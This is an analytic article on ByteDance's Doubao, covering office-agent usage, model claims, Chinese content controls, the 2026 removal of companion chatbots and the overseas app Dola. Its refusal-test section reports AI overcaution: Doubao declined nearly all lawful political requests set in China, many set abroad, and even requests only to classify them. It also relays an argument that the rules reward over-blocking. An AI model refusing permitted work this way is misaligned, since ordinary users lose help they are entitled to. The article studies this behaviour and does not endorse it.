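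财新网's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026) judged that WorkBuddy was ahead in users and Doubao Work in making money. The second claim is hard to confirm from the published numbers, since Tencent's revenue figure is larger. But Tencent got that figure by scaling seven days of sales up to a year. 吕 (2026), in *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据，AI办公进入实战期*, objected that companies normally use at least a month of sales for this. One good week could therefore have inflated Tencent's figure.

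Some of the 2 billion yuan in ByteDance's revenue figure may come from companies that were already paying for Feishu, which had more than 3 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue in 2025. 吕 credited Feishu's customers with much of Doubao Work's quick start. An industry source told 吕 that WorkBuddy spreads from individual employees to their employers, while Doubao Work and Qwen Office start with companies that already use Feishu or Alibaba's equivalent, DingTalk.

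QuestMobile ranked Doubao Work third in October. It had 19.3 million monthly users across all devices, behind Qwen Office with 46.7 million and WorkBuddy with 36.7 million (界面, *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一*, 2026). Tencent had ranked first among office agents in QuestMobile's September data (李, *3大巨头、19款应用，争抢AI时代的第一张船票*, 2026).

ByteDance's claim of 8 million daily users is compatible with third place. It would mean that about two in five of Doubao Work's 19.3 million monthly users use it on any given day, compared with a little over one in four for WorkBuddy. Doubao Work may therefore have a smaller but more regular audience, as one would expect of software that an employer provides. However, the comparison mixes company figures for November with QuestMobile's for October.

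The office rankings are also much less reliable than those for chatbots. QuestMobile's total for the office category was 193 million users in October, up 84.4% from July, which implies about 105 million in July. Xsignal's figures imply about 13 million for July, so the two firms can't be counting the same products. Xsignal gave Qwen Office only 1.2 million monthly users in August, so Qwen Office's first place in October reflects either very fast growth or a much broader definition.

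On 12 November ByteDance added outside models to Doubao Work, including versions of Kimi, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI's GLM, though it had responded to DeepSeek's rise in 2025 by keeping the Doubao app on its own models. *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026) lists the outside models alongside two of ByteDance's own, Doubao 2.1 Lite and Pro. Customers use up their allowance faster with some models than with others. WorkBuddy already offered DeepSeek and other outside models, which 吕's industry source gave as one reason for its early lead.

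The newest addition is a set of "AI coworkers", which ByteDance opened to business customers in early December. According to TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026), each one has a name, a department and a manager in Feishu, and joins the organisation through an approval process. Staff can give them tasks in chats, documents and meetings. With permission, they can also look up and change records in a company's sales or factory systems. ByteDance says that more than 1,000 companies have connected to the service, for jobs ranging from weekly reports to restocking shops.

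### The phone assistant, the chat team and Xiaodou

ByteDance also offers Doubao as an assistant built into phones. A second generation of the "Doubao phone" went on sale in September 2026, and reports soon followed that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was forcing the phone's users offline. The assistant's makers advised owners of one model, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, to stop repeatedly trying to log in, Yicai reported on 27 September. An assistant that works across a phone needs other companies to allow it in their apps, and some of the most popular apps belong to ByteDance's competitors.

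The same month, ByteDance began cutting about half of the roughly 50-person team that planned and evaluated Doubao's chat functions, according to the LatePost report that TechNode relayed. Some were to join the teams working on Feishu or on making money from Doubao, and others might be dismissed. A second team, which trained models for conversation, was also shrinking. ByteDance was still improving the chatbot but evidently thought this now needed fewer people.

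ByteDance's next consumer product is Xiaodou, a personal assistant meant to take the initiative in helping people complete tasks. At the end of September, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026) described internal plans for a separate app. The Doubao team opened an invitation-only test on 24 November and gave testers a limited amount of free use, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026). ByteDance plans to move Xiaodou's abilities into the main Doubao app gradually, but has not said when it will do so or when Xiaodou itself will open to everyone.

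## Claimed abilities, content controls and the overseas app

In June 2024, a month after ByteDance put its models on sale at very low prices, the best of them, Doubao Pro, scored 75.96 on FlagEval, a test platform run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. GPT-4 scored 76.11, a gap too small to mean much, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, in May.

### ByteDance's claims for its models

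ByteDance's review of the year, *8 Key Moments of Doubao Large Models in 2024* (2024), described an upgraded Doubao Pro as comparable to GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. Sixteen months earlier, the head of the Grace project had admitted how far behind it was. The review also said the models could take in 3 million words at once and needed only 15 seconds per million tokens to start answering.

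In January 2025 the Chinese technology site DoNews reported that ByteDance had launched Doubao 1.5 Pro, with an overall score above GPT-4o's. ByteDance had again compared its model with one that was no longer the best available. OpenAI already had o1, which was stronger at reasoning, and DeepSeek released R1 the same week.

Later claims were vaguer. In December 2025 the launch report on Doubao 1.8 placed the model's ability to carry out tasks using text, images and video in the "global first tier". ByteDance released the Doubao 2.0 models on 14 February 2026 and said it had optimised them for large-scale business use, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026). In April Volcano Engine's Tan Dai said these models had also entered the world's first tier, the state newspaper 科技日报 (2026) reported. He cited their understanding of images and video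 and their handling of complicated tasks. Nobody has defined which models belong to this tier or what score they need, so the claim is almost impossible to disprove.

ByteDance released Doubao 2.1 on 23 June 2026, and Doubao Work was still using it in November. DoNews's launch coverage was more specific this time, claiming that 2.1 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in working as an agent, writing software and handling several kinds of media. Another DoNews headline placed only its coding in the international first tier. Both appeared on launch day, so they carry less weight than a score from an outside tester such as FlagEval.

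Sales figures don't establish how capable the models are. *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026) reports that Volcano Engine had 49.5% of China's market for AI models sold through public clouds, and more than 1.1 million business and individual developers. Customers evidently find the models good enough to pay for, but they may also be choosing them for their price.

ByteDance's claims about its video models are easier to check. Tan announced Seedance 2.5 in June and said it would produce a 30-second clip in one go and accept up to 50 reference files. He expected to release it in early July, but it came out on 31 July, with both features. In October, ByteDance offered some film and television companies a version with 4K resolution.

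Test scores are also a poor guide to the advice people get from the app. In May 2026 a story spread that parents had followed Doubao's advice and given their month-old baby only 60 ml of milk per feed. The Doubao team denied that the chatbot had recommended this and accused social media accounts of exaggerating. It said the reply had included a total for the day and advice to see a doctor. This is ByteDance's account of its own product, but the case shows how heavily people may rely on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

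DoNews reported in April 2026 that more than 70 of the people who build ByteDance's models had left Seed within about a year, 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent.

### Content rules and filters

ByteDance opened Doubao to the public in August 2023 under China's interim measures on generative AI. Article 4 of the measures requires providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, according to the summary in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Article 17 requires a security assessment and filing before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia.

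The measures prohibit certain kinds of chatbot output but leave each company to work out how to prevent it. Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages companies to block too much. A forbidden answer can get the provider into trouble with the regulator, while an unnecessary refusal only annoys a user.

A company can control answers at four points. The first is the training data, because a model picks up the slant of the text it learns from, even when no one intends it to. Fortune (2026) described a study in *Nature* of how Chinese state media reach language models. The study identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%, so American models absorb some of this material too.

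The company can also train the model to decline certain requests, as DeepSeek probably did with R1. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's evasions on political questions persist across languages and carry over to smaller models trained on its answers. A filter outside the model would not carry over in this way.

A separate filter can stop a question before it reaches the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with propaganda, found that Moonshot AI's system blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi could respond. A provider can also check the finished answer and withhold or replace it.

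Registration commits ByteDance to these duties, but the public cannot learn from it which of the four methods Doubao uses. Outside tests can measure how often Doubao refuses but give only hints about where the refusals come from.

### Tests of what Doubao refuses

The most detailed evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' test of ten models, published in September 2026. They wrote 216 political requests on 18 subjects in three areas: labour and the economy, elections, and civil liberties. All the requests were framed as coming from an "ordinary citizen" and concerned lawful, non-violent activity. Half asked for help organising other people, for example in a strike or a petition, and half asked for help with research or writing that one person would do alone. Half of the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it.

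Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. For instance, one version asked for help with a peaceful strike over the minimum wage in Guangzhou and Wuhan, and another set the same strike in Lyon and Marseille. If a model helps with the French version but not the Chinese one, general caution about strikes can't explain the difference.

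| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Extra refusals when the request involved organising people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 42 points |
| Four American models, average | 22.9% | 0.0% | 14.5 points |

Doubao refused 71 of the 72 requests about China, including nearly all of those that supported the government. It stood out mainly on requests about politics in foreign countries, refusing 44 of the 72, while DeepSeek and Kimi refused only eight each.

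The last column helps explain this. Doubao refused almost every request about China, whether or not it involved organising people, so nearly all of its 49-point difference must come from the foreign and invented settings. In those settings, it seems to have refused most requests to organise people and helped with most of the solitary research and writing. Doubao apparently has both a strict rule about Chinese politics and a broader reluctance to help with political organising anywhere.

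A follow-up test in Chinese supports this. The researchers asked the four Chinese models only to classify each request by whether it involved organising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi always answered. Doubao refused 62 times out of 432, and 61 of those refusals concerned political organising in China. It answered when the request concerned non-political events in Chinese cities, such as a charity book drive. Its refusals used stock wording, such as "I cannot provide an answer to this question". This is consistent with a filter that reacts to the question, though a model can also learn a stock reply in training.

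A high refusal rate can reflect safeguards against abuse as well as censorship. Liu and colleagues also gave the models 58 requests for help with abuses such as rigging elections, persecuting ethnic groups or suppressing an opposition. Most people would want a chatbot to refuse these. Doubao refused 96.6% of them, more than any of the American models. GPT-5.5 refused 89.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 20.7%.

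The results may not match what people see in the Doubao app. The researchers tested the models through the developer interface and didn't give a version number for Doubao. The requests in the table were also in English, while most of the app's users presumably write in Chinese. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about other countries shrank from 62 to 18 points for the four Chinese models together, partly because the models more often gave a heavily qualified, partial answer instead of refusing. Such answers made up more than a fifth of the total in Chinese, compared with about 2% in English. AI reviewers sorted the responses, but their labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480.

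The comparison with American models doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference either, because the companies also use different training data and methods. The American models also refused more requests about China than about other countries, though far less often.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, also inspected Doubao and four other Chinese apps in 2025 and warned the public about them in November, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025). The inspectors judged some of the apps' content strongly biased towards China. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Doubao broke 10 of 15 data security rules, compared with 11 for Alibaba's Tongyi and eight for DeepSeek. Common faults included requesting location data and collecting screenshots. Taiwan's government has a stake in the subject, and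 the security score does not measure what the chatbot will discuss.

Several better-known studies left Doubao out. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, including Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the questions, and the Western ones no more than 3%. Lin and Sadeghi's *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (2025) tested Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Yuanbao on false claims that Beijing promotes. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), covered DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen. Researchers have paid less attention to Doubao than to some of its smaller competitors, perhaps because those are better known abroad.

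### The end of custom chatbots, July 2026

In 2026 China added rules about the attachment people form to chatbots, supplementing its 2023 measures on what they write. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025. The draft barred content including gambling, obscenity, violence and threats to national security, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The administration and four other government departments issued the final rules on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July, Jiang Chenglong reported for China Daily in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026).

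The rules cover AI that imitates a human personality and way of communicating "to provide sustained emotional interaction". The government's reasons included addiction, harm to mental health, extremism and leaks of private information, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. Customer service bots, educational tools and workplace assistants are exempt if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction. The AI coworkers that ByteDance began selling in December each have a name and a manager, but they are presumably exempt as workplace assistants.

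Companion services remain legal. Their providers must carry out safety assessments, take steps against addiction and give extra protection to children and elderly people, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explained in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* argues that the rules are unusual because they focus on emotional dependency itself, regardless of what the chatbot says.

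On 4 July, ByteDance notified Doubao users that it would close the custom chatbot feature on 15 July, and Alibaba made a similar announcement for Qwen the same day, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). After 15 July, users could no longer create or talk to these characters, but they could still read their old conversations and settings for three months. ByteDance advised them to save anything important as screenshots or text. TechNode (2026) reported that the data could not be recovered after 15 October.

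Many users were angry. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026) reported protests over the loss of chat histories, and said Tencent had already removed a similar feature from Yuanbao in June. Users had only 11 days before they lost characters that some had been talking to since 2023.

Taiwan's United Daily News linked the closure to controversy over custom chatbots that predicted gambling results or digitally undressed people in photographs. These problems involve illegal or abusive content rather than emotional dependency, and a company would have had reason to act on them even without the new rules.

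ByteDance and Alibaba said they closed the feature because they were unsure how the rules would apply, according to Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*. That is plausible, because Doubao users had created millions of custom chatbots, and ByteDance would have had to separate the companions from the harmless writing assistants and language teachers. Closing the whole feature was simpler, but it removed chatbots that the rules might have allowed.

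Doubao's monthly audience kept growing after the closure, but average time per user fell between June and September. The closure may explain part of that fall, because people who talked to a companion every day probably spent longer in the app than most.

### Cici, now Dola

Both sets of rules apply to services for the public in China, so they do not cover the assistant that ByteDance runs for users abroad. ByteDance launched it as Cici in August 2023, the same month as Doubao, and later renamed it Dola. In *TikTok's new challenges*, an undated blog post probably from the app's first months, Haebom wrote that Cici had passed 10 million downloads on Google Play and offered chatbots with different roles, including virtual boyfriends. The download figure covers installations on Android phones and doesn't show how many people kept using the app.

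For more than two years Cici, unlike Doubao, ran on OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, as Wired reported in October 2025. ByteDance was therefore relying on American models for its chatbot abroad while telling customers in China that its own models had matched or beaten GPT-4o. Its models may have been weaker in languages other than Chinese, or ByteDance may have wanted to keep Chinese restrictions out of an international product, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

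ByteDance began moving its overseas app to its own Seed models in February 2026, the month it released Doubao 2.0, and finished in April. The move is better evidence of ByteDance's confidence in its models than any claim that they are first-tier, because users abroad can easily switch to ChatGPT or Gemini if the answers get worse. Cost may also have mattered, since ByteDance no longer has to pay a competitor for each answer.

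Before the change, Cici probably answered questions about Chinese politics much more freely than Doubao did, unless ByteDance added a filter. In Liu and colleagues' test, Doubao refused all but one of the requests about China, while the four American models, which included two GPT models and a Gemini model, refused fewer than a quarter on average.

Since April, whether Dola shares Doubao's restrictions has depended on how ByteDance applies them. If ByteDance builds them into the models during training, Dola may have inherited them, much as smaller models inherited the evasions of DeepSeek's R1. If they come from a separate filter on the Chinese service, ByteDance can leave that filter off abroad. Liu and colleagues could not tell which was the case, and none of the refusal tests covered Cici or Dola. Putting the same 216 requests to Doubao and Dola would show whether the two apps now treat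 Chinese politics differently.
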